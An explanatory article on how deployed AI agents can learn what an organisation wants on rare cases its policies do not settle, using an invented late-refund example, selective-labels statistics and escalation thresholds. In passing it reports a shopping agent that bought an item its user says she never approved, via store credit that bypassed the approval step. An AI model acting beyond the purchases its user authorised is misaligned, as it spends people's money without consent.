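# How deployed AI systems can learn organisational judgement on rare edge cases

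## What organisational judgement is and where edge cases arise

Organisational judgement is what the people entitled to decide for an organisation would want done in a particular case if they knew the facts and had thought them through. Employees learn it over years from colleagues, managers and cases that went badly. Companies and public bodies now also give work to AI systems, which start from written instructions that cannot settle every case. Learning what the organisation wants in the remaining cases depends partly on machine learning, and at least as much on asking people, keeping records and testing changes.

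The work is ordinary. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm, sells customer service departments AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take a series of actions by themselves. Its latest agents predict returns and process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

### The terms

A deployed system is an AI model together with its instructions, tools and stored records, doing real work for an organisation. The choice of model greatly affects how well the system performs. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 100 everyday tasks, nearly all of them in five different harnesses (the software through which a model reads files and takes action). Average pass rates ranged from 18.8% (GPT-6 Luna) to 62.5% (GPT-6 Astra) across models, but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across harnesses.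 However, these tasks were personal errands, and the files provided contained the material needed for an answer. Even with a stronger model, somebody has to supply information about what a particular retailer does about late returns.

The organisation may also be liable for what the system does. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible when its website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business* recounts that the airline had argued it was not liable for the chatbot's information.

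A policy is the organisation's written instructions for a kind of work. An exception is a decision that departs from the policy with the organisation's approval. An edge case is a rare case that the policy does not cover, covers ambiguously or covers wrongly.

A shopping agent's mishap shows how a rule can fail to cover a case. One user told Mint, in *Personal AI agents are great*, that her agent sends her a link to approve any credit card purchase. It then bought her a bikini that she says she never approved. She attributes this to the purchase using store credit, which the approval step did not cover.

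Ambiguity is more common, and it may soon matter more. Birnbaum (2026), in *Your Customers Just Got an AI Agent*, argues that every refund policy contains phrases slightly open to interpretation, and that customers' own AI agents will find and dispute them in large numbers. This is an opinion column that relies on examples from social media, but if it is right, a clause that one customer a year used to dispute could come up every day. The case would then no longer be rare, though how to resolve it would be just as unsettled.

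For a policy that covers a case wrongly, Sahota (2026), in *AI Is a Stickler for the Rules, but Rules Don’t See Everything*, imagines veteran fraud investigators who keep rejecting one category of automated alert. They may have learned over thousands of cases that a behaviour which looks suspicious under the policy is usually legitimate. No manual records this, so a company that automates the documented process leaves it out. (The investigators may also just have a bad habit, which is a separate problem.)

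In the definition of organisational judgement, "entitled to decide" excludes a clerk who approves a case without authority. "On reflection" excludes a snap answer that the same person would later take back, and "with the facts before them" excludes an answer that a missing fact would have changed. The definition therefore describes what people *would* want under good conditions, and their actual decisions are evidence of varying quality about that. The definition also implies that an organisation can lack a judgement on some cases. If the people entitled to decide would still disagree after discussing a case, a system has no judgement to learn until one of them settles the matter.

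### Cases that only look like edge cases

Many failures of deployed systems occur on cases that policy already settles. If a careful employee with the policy, every relevant fact and as much time as she needs could work out the answer, the case is not an edge case, however badly the system handled it.

Sometimes the system simply makes an error. In one test in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a customer asks for a refund, and the policy requires the agent to offer a service credit first. The test compared three ways of connecting the agent to its tools and policies, with 30 trials each. The agent retrieved the policy in all 90 trials but took the required credit step in only 54. Nobody needs to consult a manager about the other 36, because the written policy already covered what the agent should do.

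Other cases have a settled answer that takes work to reach. In one of the tasks that Koc and colleagues set, an assistant has to find a restaurant that everyone at a dinner can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one place as open, but an email confirms a private hire there that evening; another place has a table free, at the more distant of its two branches. The records conflict and yet only one venue fits, and 522 of 531 attempts found it. (Most attempts failed the task all the same, 331 of them only because they did not name the files behind the answer.)

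Spotting duplicate invoices is a business example of the same thing. Teo's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* describes a test of four model combinations on 44 supplier invoices. Every failure was in spotting duplicates, which required applying five competing rules at once. The most expensive combination did worst, resolving 91% of the invoices without help, while a mid-priced one resolved all 44. This is a hard computation, but it had a right answer because the errors in the test invoices were clearly defined.

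Cases where the agent is missing facts are the easiest to confuse with edge cases, because the two can look identical to the agent. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) covers actions that look normal and that the user requested, but that break the organisation's policy because of facts the agent can't see, such as who a document's recipient is or where the document came from. The paper's checking program, Sentinel, simulates each proposed action on a structured store of facts about the organisation and looks for broken rules. It matched human reviewers' labels with 92.99% accuracy, so most of these cases could be settled with facts the agent didn't have access to.

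The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A better model may prevent a skipped step or a wrong sum, but it cannot supply a decision that nobody has made. For that, someone has to ask a manager. Real cases can involve both problems. *AI Agents Still Need Human Judgment* (Smith, 2026) mentions a customer service agent that correctly determines that a refund request falls outside the standard window but overlooks a promise someone made in an earlier conversation. Access to records could let the agent find the promise, but deciding what to do about it would still take judgement.

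### An invented example: the late return

In an invented example, a retailer uses an AI agent to handle refund requests, and its policy allows refunds within 30 days. A customer asks for a refund on day 34. A staff member had told her she could return the item after a trip. A manager approves the refund.

Those are all the facts, and it is far from obvious what the approval should teach the agent about the next late return. Three variations, also invented, show how this case differs from other kinds of problem. If the customer had asked on day 12 and the agent had refused her, the agent would have made a plain error. If she had bought the item in a discounted bundle and paid partly with a voucher, the amount due might be hard to compute, but the retailer's terms would determine it. If the staff member had written the promise into a system that the agent could not open, the agent would be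 missing a fact. In the original case, the agent can see the promise and has counted the days correctly. Whether the 30-day rule covers the case rightly, wrongly or not at all depends on what the retailer wants done about such promises, and the rule contains nothing on that.

### Edge cases in real work

*RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026), one of the clearer reports from that year, describes an agent platform at Tencent, the Chinese internet company. For 78 days, the platform helped operate the systems that recommend products to customers in three of the company's business lines. The agent prepares data, starts training jobs, diagnoses problems and drafts changes to settings. A human operator decides whether to apply the changes.

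The platform's developers give two reasons for keeping the operator. Some of the agent's diagnoses made sense on their own terms but broke business limits that the agent could not see, which is the missing-fact problem again. And some operators based decisions on things nobody had written into the agent's files, such as an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze. Somebody could have recorded the date of a campaign, but it is harder to write down how much the campaign should change a recommendation, and that part looks like organisational judgement in the full sense. The account is good evidence that such decisions occur but poor evidence of how often, because the developers are describing their own platform and had by then only piloted the operator-approval procedure, in 16 runs over eight days with test users.

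*Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger operation, a pricing system at a municipal tourism enterprise with more than 1,000 active pricing policies. The system processed 3,960 orders in six months, and the team managing orders shrank from 15–20 people to three. New policies often include conditions that the system's designers did not foresee, such as an age bracket or a clause for one contract. Nearly half of the orders need a person to edit the list of items before the system can give a quotation. Much of this editing supplies or corrects facts, because customers send most orders as screenshots of chat messages and the trip they describe often differs from the trip they take. The share of orders that need editing is therefore not a measure of how often edge cases arise.

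The same caution applies to figures from the company behind the invoice test, which processes over $75 billion in supplier invoices a year. One of its regional divisions handles 97% of its invoices without human intervention and another only 67%. Teo attributes the gap to problems such as suppliers with several bank accounts, inconsistent tax treatment and credit notes that existing systems cannot process. Some of these problems call for judgement and others for better software. An organisation that wants to know how many edge cases it has will probably need to sort its own cases.

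### Four places to store what a system learns

Once a person has decided a case, the decision can enter the deployed system in four places.

Instructions and skill files are the most direct option. A skill file is a written procedure that an AI agent reads before or while doing a task. The Tencent platform had 29 skills, documented in 8,971 lines of text. In the invented example, the retailer could add a sentence about promises made by staff. Anyone could read it, and people with permission could delete it. But the model may read the sentence and still not act on it, as happened with the service credit.

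Stored records are material the system looks up when needed, such as past decisions, customer notes or known problems. At Tencent, each skill file contains a table of pitfalls, and a program compiles these tables into a searchable store of 400 entries, which the agent consults whenever it plans. When the team added a skill for a new business line, its 12 pitfalls entered the store without code changes. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) proposes a more general version, a shared store of an organisation's procedures that people govern and agents consult. Its trial so far covers one made-up purchasing process.

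Program code runs outside the model and does the same thing every time. In the tourism system, the model reads the order and picks which branch of a pricing policy applies, and code then calculates the price. Code also searches for every combination of ticket bundles that exactly matches an order, which is laborious but requires no judgement. The retailer could use code to block any refund after day 30 that lacks a manager's approval. Code is the most dependable of the four places, provided that somebody can state the condition exactly, which is hard to do for a condition such as "after a sincere promise".

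A model's weights are the numbers that training changes. Zhang and colleagues periodically train their model further on logs of past orders, and they report that it gets better at turning policy documents into structured rules and at matching orders to them. Training can pass on patterns that nobody has put into words. But nobody can read the weights to find out what the model learned about late returns, and removing one bad lesson is much harder than deleting a sentence.

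### From a noticed case to a tested change

Five steps lead from an edge case to a changed system: noticing the case, asking a person, recording the answer, encoding it, and testing the change.

An agent has to notice an edge case before it can ask about it. If it sees only "day 34", it will apply the 30-day rule and move on. Agents usually ask by escalating, which means passing a case to a person instead of deciding it. When the invoice system that Teo helped to build cannot resolve a problem, it drafts a summary and a recommended action for the reviewer. People also step in unasked by overriding the system, which means replacing its decision with another.

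A precedent is a decision recorded with its reasons, so that people or systems can compare later cases with it. Agents often omit facts when they record what they have learned. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) tested whether fifteen models could do the job of an engineer whom a software supplier sends to find out what a customer needs. The customer disclosed 4,122 facts in answer to the models' questions, and 874 of these (21.2%) never reached the final document. In one run, Grok 4.7 recovered 82% of the facts it was meant to discover but left out the limits on response time, which were crucial to the delivery.

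Encoding means putting the answer into one or more of the four places. Mukesh Bansal, who runs the company NuPlay AI, gives a hypothetical example in the Hindustan Times of what happens without encoding. A retailer's agent treats the return of a damaged item as a change of mind and applies the wrong refund policy. An employee corrects the case. Weeks later, the agent makes the same mistake on a near-identical claim because the correction changed only the first customer's refund.

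Testing is last because a change made for one case affects others. Testers usually use held-out cases, which are decided cases that the organisation keeps out of learning and uses only to measure the system. They look for improvements and for regressions, which are cases that the system once handled correctly and now gets wrong. Suppose the retailer in the invented example tells its agent to honour promises made by staff. The customer with the trip gets her refund, but the agent may also refund anyone who writes in on day 90 and mentions a promise, including people it would have correctly refused the week before.

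## Why observing rare cases does not reveal what the organisation wants

In the invented refund example, the agent can store everything about the manager's decision (day 34, a staff member's promise, a trip, an approval) and still be unable to work out whether to refund the next customer who turns up late. Many different rules fit the one approval, and similar cases are too rare to narrow them down much. The approval may also have been a mistake, and nobody can look up what would have happened after a refusal. The retailer may also have had no view on such promises until the manager had to decide. A remedy for one of these four obstacles often doesn't help with the others.

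### One approval fits many rules

Suppose the case has four yes/no features, all present: the customer is less than a week late, a staff member promised her a return, she has been on a trip, and the request covers a single item. Suppose also that the manager approves a request if it has every feature on a certain list. Each of the four features is either on the list or not, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. The strictest requires all four features, and the loosest has an empty list and approves every request. All 16 rules approve this refund, so the approval excludes none of them.

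Even if a hundred late customers with the same four features all got their money back, the same 16 rules would still fit. Only a case that lacks at least one of those features can separate the rules. If the next customer differs only in being two months late, eight of the rules approve her refund and eight do not. Constructed questions, the subject of a later section, can present such a case before one occurs.

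Sixteen is also too low, because it counts only rules that are simple lists. The manager may instead approve if there was a promise *or* the customer is less than a week late, or may honour promises only for single items. Four yes/no features can occur in 16 combinations, and if a rule can assign "approve" or "refuse" to each combination independently, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. The approval fixes the answer for one combination, which leaves half of the rules, 32,768. For each of the other 15 combinations, exactly half of the remaining rules give "approve" and half give "refuse", so an agent that started with no preference among the rules has learned nothing about those combinations.

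In practice every learning method is biased from the start towards some rules, usually simple ones. That bias would do harm here, because the simplest of the 16 rules is to approve everything. An agent that also has the written policy could look for the smallest change that permits the refund, but "change 30 days to 34", "honour promises made by staff" and "allow extra time for travel" are all small changes, and they lead to different decisions on day 90.

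Philosophers know this as part of the rule-following problem. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in the *Philosophical Investigations* that one can interpret a rule so that any action agrees with it. Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein gives an arithmetical example. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 may have been following the rule for addition, or a rule that gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and 5 in all other cases. Every answer so far fits both rules. Kripke's sceptic goes further and denies that any fact about the person, including her own thoughts, settles which rule she meant. A retailer has an easier problem because the manager can usually say what she would do on day 90, but someone has to ask her.

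### Behaviour does not identify goals

A system could instead try to infer the manager's goal, which might carry over to new cases better than her rule would. Machine learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward function, which gives a numerical score to each action in each situation, and learns behaviour that scores well. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes the inverse version as flipping the problem, so that the system observes the behaviour and tries to recover the reward function behind it.

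The main difficulty, described by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is that even behaviour that is optimal for one reward function is also optimal for many others. They call this problem degeneracy. In the extreme case, the reward is always zero and all behaviour is equally good. They suggest a heuristic that prefers reward functions under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. The heuristic assumes that the observed person acts optimally, which is not true of managers.

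Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They also suppose that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

1. They split the person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's skill, bias and error. The observer has to find a pair (p, R) that produces the observed behaviour.
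2. Any reward function can be part of such a pair. Whatever R the observer picks, there is a planner that ignores R and simply outputs the observed behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore puts no limit on what the person wants.
3. The natural reply is to choose the simplest pair, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every pair that fits generates the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
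4. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum, because a few extra instructions can build them from the behaviour. One joins a reward of zero to the planner that ignores rewards. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does, with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. The third penalises whatever the person does and has a planner that always picks the worst option.
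5. The same reversal works on a sensible explanation. Flip the sign of every reward, and use a planner that flips it back before acting. The behaviour is unchanged and the program is hardly longer, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's real goals from their exact opposite.
6. The sensible explanation is probably *more* complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how far each bias distorts each decision. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

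Steps 2 to 5 are close to proofs, although the steps about simplicity depend on a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined exactly. Step 6 is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and how they are likely to go wrong, and that observation alone cannot supply them.

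Nobody will build a refund agent that suspects managers of wanting to break promises and always failing, but the explanation with zero reward has a realistic counterpart in a manager who approves whatever reaches her late in the day. Her approvals would look the same in the log as those of a manager who cares about promises. Counting approvals as evidence of what the retailer wants therefore requires assuming that managers mostly approve what it wants. This assumption is fair for routine refunds, where managers get plenty of practice, but less so for cases that each of them sees once.

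### How long a rare case takes to appear

A longer record would narrow down the rules if it included enough late returns that differ from the first one, and the waiting time is easy to estimate. Suppose that a kind of case makes up a fraction ε of all requests, and that requests are independent of one another. The chance that a given request is of some other kind is 1 − ε, so the chance that n requests in a row are all of other kinds is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), this chance is at most e^(−εn). To keep the chance of missing the case entirely at or below δ, it is enough that e^(−εn) ≤ δ. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

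n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε

For a 95% chance of seeing the case at least once, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3. The system therefore needs about 30,000 requests to have that chance of seeing a case that occurs once in 10,000. At the pace of the municipal tourism business in the previous section, 30,000 orders would take nearly four years.

A single sighting yields a single decision, which, as the count of rules showed, may exclude very little. Asking for more raises the number quickly:

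| What the organisation wants a 95% chance of seeing | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| One case of a kind that occurs once in 1,000 requests | about 3,000 |
| One case of a kind that occurs once in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| At least one case of each of 100 such kinds | about 76,000 |
| Ten cases of one such kind | about 157,000 |

The third row matters because rare kinds of case can be common in total. If there are 100 kinds and each occurs once in 10,000 requests, one request in 100 belongs to one of them. An agent could handle an edge case every day and still go months without seeing a particular kind.

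The formula also works in reverse. If an agent handles 3,000 requests without meeting a certain kind of case, we can be 95% confident that the case is rarer than about 1 in 1,000. A trouble-free trial of that size is therefore weak evidence about rarer cases.

Real requests are not independent, which mostly makes the problem worse. If one shop assistant makes the same promise to everybody, twenty late returns may arrive in a fortnight, followed by none for years. Those twenty will share most of their features, so they will not help distinguish between many possible rules. By the time more varied cases have built up, the retailer may have changed its prices, policy or managers, and the oldest decisions may no longer be a good guide. Even so, rarity is easier for an organisation to get round than the other obstacles, because people can describe a case to a manager without waiting for it to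 happen.

### What the records leave out

Even if the retailer had a log of several hundred late returns, each entry would show only what somebody did, and people act for many reasons other than what the organisation wants. In the invented example, the entry would read "approved" even if the manager had misread the date. It would also read "approved" if she had wanted to offer store credit but the software didn't allow it, or if a refusal required a written explanation and she had a long queue.

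A decision that experienced staff make repeatedly is unlikely to be a slip, but it could be a habitual shortcut. Sahota imagines a company where fraud investigators override an AI model. Management would see exceptions, the compliance department would see deviation, and the AI team would see users who do not trust the model. The record of overrides fits all three interpretations.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) sensibly distinguishes two uses of consistent decisions. A developer who believes that the consistency comes from expertise can train a model on the decisions, while one who is unsure can use them only to evaluate the model. That belief has to come from outside the decisions, such as from a conversation with the people who made them. Logs can reflect knowledge that nobody has written down, as a logistics company's did in a case described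 in the section on writing rules, but it is difficult to tell that knowledge apart from habit.

One way to tell what the organisation wants would be to compare the results of both options, but usually nobody can see both. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), with bail as one example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases him. The defendants with known outcomes are therefore the ones judges chose to release, not a random sample of all defendants.

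*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives an example closer to the refund case. As a graduate student, D'Amour advised a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. When the model would have refused a loan that a human officer had made, the repayment record showed whether the model was right. But when the model would have made a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment record to check. Officers may also have relied on "intangibles" that nobody recorded, so the company could not safely assume that refused applicants would have repaid like accepted ones with similar files.

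Statisticians can still put limits on what is missing. Give each bad loan a cost of 1 and each refusal of a good borrower a cost of ℓ. D'Amour shows that, with data from one group of human deciders and no further assumptions, the difference in average cost between the model and the humans lies within a range of width

(1 + ℓ) × the share of cases that the humans refused and the model would approve.

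The two ends of the range are the cases where all of these borrowers would have defaulted and where all would have repaid. For the invented retailer, suppose that an approval it would regret is as bad as a refusal it would regret (ℓ = 1), and that the only unknown is whether approving the refused requests would have turned out well. Out of 1,000 late requests, staff refused 300, and the agent would have approved 120 of those. The agent could therefore do anywhere from 0.12 per request worse than staff to 0.12 better, a range of 2 × 0.12 = 0.24. Adding more requests of the same kind to the log would not narrow this range, because it would still not show how the refused requests would have turned out.

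The real refund problem is harder than lending in one respect. A lender knows the result of refusing a loan, because a loan it never made cannot default. A retailer does not find out whether a customer it refused would have stayed if it had approved the refund, or whether a customer it approved would have accepted a refusal without complaint.

Differences between decision-makers can partly solve this problem. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) considers settings in which several people apply different rules to similar groups of cases, and cases are assigned almost at random. One person might approve someone whom another would refuse, so the lenient decisions supply some of the results missing from the strict ones. A retailer with several managers could use this for ordinary late returns, but edge cases may be too rare for two managers ever to see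 the same kind.

The assumptions behind exact answers are also hardest to defend for edge cases. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates under two conditions. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded facts, whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. The second is that every kind of case has a real chance of producing a recorded outcome. The first condition fails if managers respond to a customer's tone of voice and the log doesn't record it. The second fails if staff refuse everybody after day 60, because no amount of data will then show what happens when they agree.

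Even with a full set of results, the retailer would still have to decide which results count. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) recalls an example from economics about a garage that pays its mechanics for each completed repair. The mechanics then have a reason to recommend unnecessary repairs, since the garage can easily count repairs but cannot easily measure honest diagnosis. A refund agent that learned from the cost of refunds would have a similar defect, because the accounts show what each refund cost but not how much the retailer gains when customers can rely on its staff.

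### When the organisation has not decided

In the example so far, the retailer wants something definite and the agent has trouble finding out what. But quite possibly nobody at the retailer has ever considered whether a shop assistant can extend a deadline by telling a customer so.

Economists and legal scholars have studied the same problem in contracts for decades. A complete contract would state what each side must do in every possible situation, and real contracts almost never do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably do not intend it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same point to language models, where a complete specification would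 have to define the right behaviour for every possible input and output, and there are far too many to list.

Contracts have gaps for different reasons, which leave an organisation in different positions. Sometimes the people who write a contract fail to imagine a situation, or decide that it is not worth the effort of drafting. Sometimes they cannot describe a condition clearly enough for a court to enforce. They also leave some gaps on purpose, because they may expect to renegotiate once they know more, or may want a third party with better information, such as a judge, to fill the gap when a dispute arises.

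Any of these could explain why the invented retailer's policy does not mention promises. If the retailer has a settled practice that it thought too obvious to write down, the agent has a judgement to discover. If it left the matter to branch managers, it has decided only who makes the decision. If the situation never occurred to anyone, there is nothing to discover, and the manager who approves the refund on day 34 is making the retailer's decision for the first time.

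A first decision of this sort is a poor basis for generalising. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's answers about their own values changed with the order of the questions, and other research in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. The manager might well approve if she first reads that the customer relied on a promise, and refuse if she first reads that the customer missed the deadline. She may not have thought it through yet. If an agent then turns her approval into a standing rule, it commits the retailer to a policy that nobody there chose.

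The economic literature also suggests deciding who has authority over matters the contract does not cover. In the models that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield review, joint profit is highest when this authority goes to the party whose decisions on those matters affect that profit most. The equivalent for a deployed system is a named person or team with authority over each kind of gap in its instructions.

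### What a capable model can infer from general norms

People cope with these obstacles all the time. A new employee who saw the day-34 approval would assume, without considering 32,768 rules, that the promise mattered and the number of items did not, and she would probably be right. The strongest argument against this section's pessimism is that a capable AI model can now do the same.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain how people handle situations their instructions do not cover, using the example of a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room. One day a vase stands in her path. Her contract does not mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she reads the contract together with everything she knows about what other people would blame her for. Lawyers call such unwritten requirements implied terms. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.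 In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treated giving machines the ability to infer these requirements as a research programme. Language models have since learned from vast amounts of human writing, including a great deal about promises, deadlines and unhappy customers.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result is consistent with this. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so people must share normative assumptions that do not come from observing behaviour alone. The refund log lacks these assumptions, but a model that has absorbed them from text can dismiss most of the 65,536 rules at once. It can also make a sensible guess about a case it has never seen, which weakens the argument from rarity as well.

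Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, provide some of the best evidence for the objection. They used mathematics tutoring conversations with pupils in the first to fifth grades. Each ends with a pupil's mistake, and the data include both a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read 320 of these conversations and wrote a guide to how expert teachers respond. They mainly compared this guide with a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors. GPT-4o also wrote one guide without seeing any conversations, and another from the conversations but with exactly three steps.

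In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each guide to answer 122 mistakes that the guides were not based on, then scored the answers from 0 to 10 for usefulness, care and sounding human. Answers based on the conversation guide scored 0.25 points higher on average than those based on the interview guide, and 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies. In the second experiment, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics wrote the replies themselves. Without a guide, they scored 0.84 points below the experts on usefulness and care. The interview guide cut the gap to 0.43, and the conversation guide removed it (−0.09), although the uncertainty is too large to show that these novices equalled the experts.

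So a model can read a record of decisions and write useful guidance that experts did not give when asked. Cho and colleagues repeated the first experiment with two newer Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the conversation guide again beat the interview guide. With Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from March 2024, the conversation guide did not help. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models than any of these, which may well do better.

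It is less clear that the models learned anything specific to these teachers. With Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, guides written without the conversations did not score significantly worse than guides based on them. In the GPT-4o experiment, general tips from a college's tutor-training web page matched the conversation guide on overall score, although the conversation guide did better on usefulness. Its advantage over the interview guide was clear for care and for sounding human but not for usefulness. One of the conversation guide's steps is to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, which is good advice in almost any classroom. These results support the view that models have broad knowledge of good practice, but they are much weaker evidence that models can learn one group's private standards from its records.

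The scores also measure the quality of replies, but the question for an organisation is whether a system does what the organisation wants. Eight people with tutoring experience rated a sample of replies, and their ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's (a rank correlation of 0.71 overall and 0.54 for usefulness). The model's answers scored higher than the experts' own, but neither experiment tested whether a guide could predict what a particular expert would do. If an outside judge preferred a refund agent's decisions to the managers', that would not show that the agent was doing what the retailer wanted.

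The number of examples also differs, since an organisation facing an edge case usually has one to three at best. When Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o only one to three conversations, its answers were better than the novices' but unstable, and they scored close to or below the experts'. Quality became consistently high only with many more conversations.

Tutoring also differs from refunds because teachers largely agree about how to treat a child who has made a mistake. Two retailers could have the same 30-day policy and approve the same refund on day 34 for different reasons. One depends on regular customers and honours anything its staff have promised. The other has had trouble with false claims and lets only managers extend the deadline, which this manager did. Both positions are reasonable, so even a model with an excellent grasp of human norms could not tell from the approval which retailer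 it was working for.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield anticipated this. They think giving machines a fixed set of norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. In their example, breaking the vase may be acceptable if the boxes contain equipment that a hospital urgently needs, but even then it may be unacceptable if the patients consider the vase sacred. A worker who cannot tell what the community would accept can turn to institutions that settle these questions, such as courts.

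A good guess can also hide who made the decision. If the agent refunds a customer on day 90 and gives a thoughtful reason, a reviewer may not notice that the agent, rather than anyone at the retailer, decided how long a promise lasts. The model's knowledge of norms is probably safer to use for recognising that a promise and a deadline conflict and that the policy does not specify which prevails. The agent can then ask someone entitled to decide.

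## Deciding when to pass a case to a person

An agent that asks a manager about every late return saves the retailer very little work, but if it never asks, it will sometimes make decisions that belong to the managers. When it should ask depends on the cost of a review, the cost of a mistake and how likely the agent is to make one. An organisation can usually estimate the two costs well enough, but the chance of a mistake is much harder to estimate, particularly for edge cases.

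### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the agent's own decision is wrong, L the cost of a wrong decision, and c the cost of having a person review the case. If the agent decides alone, the expected cost is pL. If it escalates to a reviewer who is always right, the cost is c. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

p > c/L

A reviewer who is wrong with probability q adds an expected cost of qL. Escalating is then cheaper when pL > c + qL, which gives

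p > c/L + q

Suppose a review costs the invented retailer $5 and a wrong decision costs it $200, mostly in lost business. If the reviewer is never wrong, the agent should escalate when its chance of error is above 5/200 = 2.5%. If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold rises to 7.5%. A case with a 6% chance of error would cost $12 on average if the agent decided it and $15 if the reviewer did.

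*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that the first rule minimises expected loss when the agent's probability estimates are accurate. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the equivalent of the second rule for an agent that hands its work to a stronger model instead of a person.

q should be the reviewer's error rate on the cases that reach her, which are mostly hard. This rate can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) points to fatigue among radiologists, pilots and judges, and proposes a rule that accounts for each expert's recent performance. If a tired manager's error rate rises from 5% to 10%, the threshold rises from 7.5% to 12.5%.

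L depends on which mistake the agent might make. Wrongly refusing a loyal customer might cost $200, while wrongly refunding a $30 item costs about $30. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold is 2.5% for the refusal and about 17% for the refund, so the same chance of error can justify escalating the refusal but not the refund.

The formula also applies only when a right answer exists. If nobody at the retailer has decided how long a staff promise lasts, p has no definite value, and the agent should escalate because it lacks the authority to choose.

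### When one answer settles several cases

So far the review has paid for itself on a single case. Suppose instead that the reviewer's answer also settles n later cases of the same kind. If the agent decides all of them alone, the expected cost is (1 + n)pL. If it asks once and reuses the answer, the expected cost is c + (1 + n)qL. Asking is cheaper when

p > q + c / ((1 + n)L)

With four later cases, the retailer's threshold falls from 7.5% to 5.5%. The case with a 6% chance of error is then worth escalating, because five such cases would cost a total of $60 on average without the person's answer and $55 with it.

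The threshold never falls below q, however many cases follow, because reusing a reviewer's answers is pointless if the reviewer is no more reliable than the agent. The agent also repeats a wrong answer in every later case. The count n should include only the cases that the answer settles. A bare "approved" may settle none, for the reasons in the previous section, whereas "we honour staff promises for up to two weeks" could settle many.

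Reviews also show how reliable the agent is. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that starts without knowing its own reliability and learns the right answer only when it escalates. For each level of confidence, the algorithm assumes the lowest accuracy that is reasonably compatible with the reviews so far, so it escalates a lot at first and less as evidence builds up. Using the plain average worked worse. A few lucky answers made the system look reliable, so it stopped escalating and never got the reviews that would have corrected the estimate.

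This caution requires many reviews. By their formula, ignoring any queue, the system would need about 550 correct answers in a row at one confidence level, in a run of 100,000 queries, before it treated its error rate at that level as below 2.5%. A retailer can collect that many for ordinary returns, but probably never for late returns after a promise.

### Estimating the chance of an error

The simplest way to estimate p is to ask the model how confident it is. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Performance Predictors* that earlier studies consistently found this stated confidence poorly calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are not right 90% of the time. Stated confidence also changes with the wording of the question. In their own content moderation tests, it still added some useful information to other signals, but asking the model to reason step by step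 raised its stated confidence without making it more accurate.

A system can also answer the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Disagreement shows that the model is unsure, but a model with a fixed misunderstanding will repeat the same mistake. Saketos and colleagues generated 20 answers to each question with small Qwen models from Alibaba, which newer models have since overtaken. Agreement was a useful guide on two sets of mathematics problems but told them very little on medical exam questions. On the medical questions, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed, and a system that took agreement at face value cost far more than one that learned from reviews.

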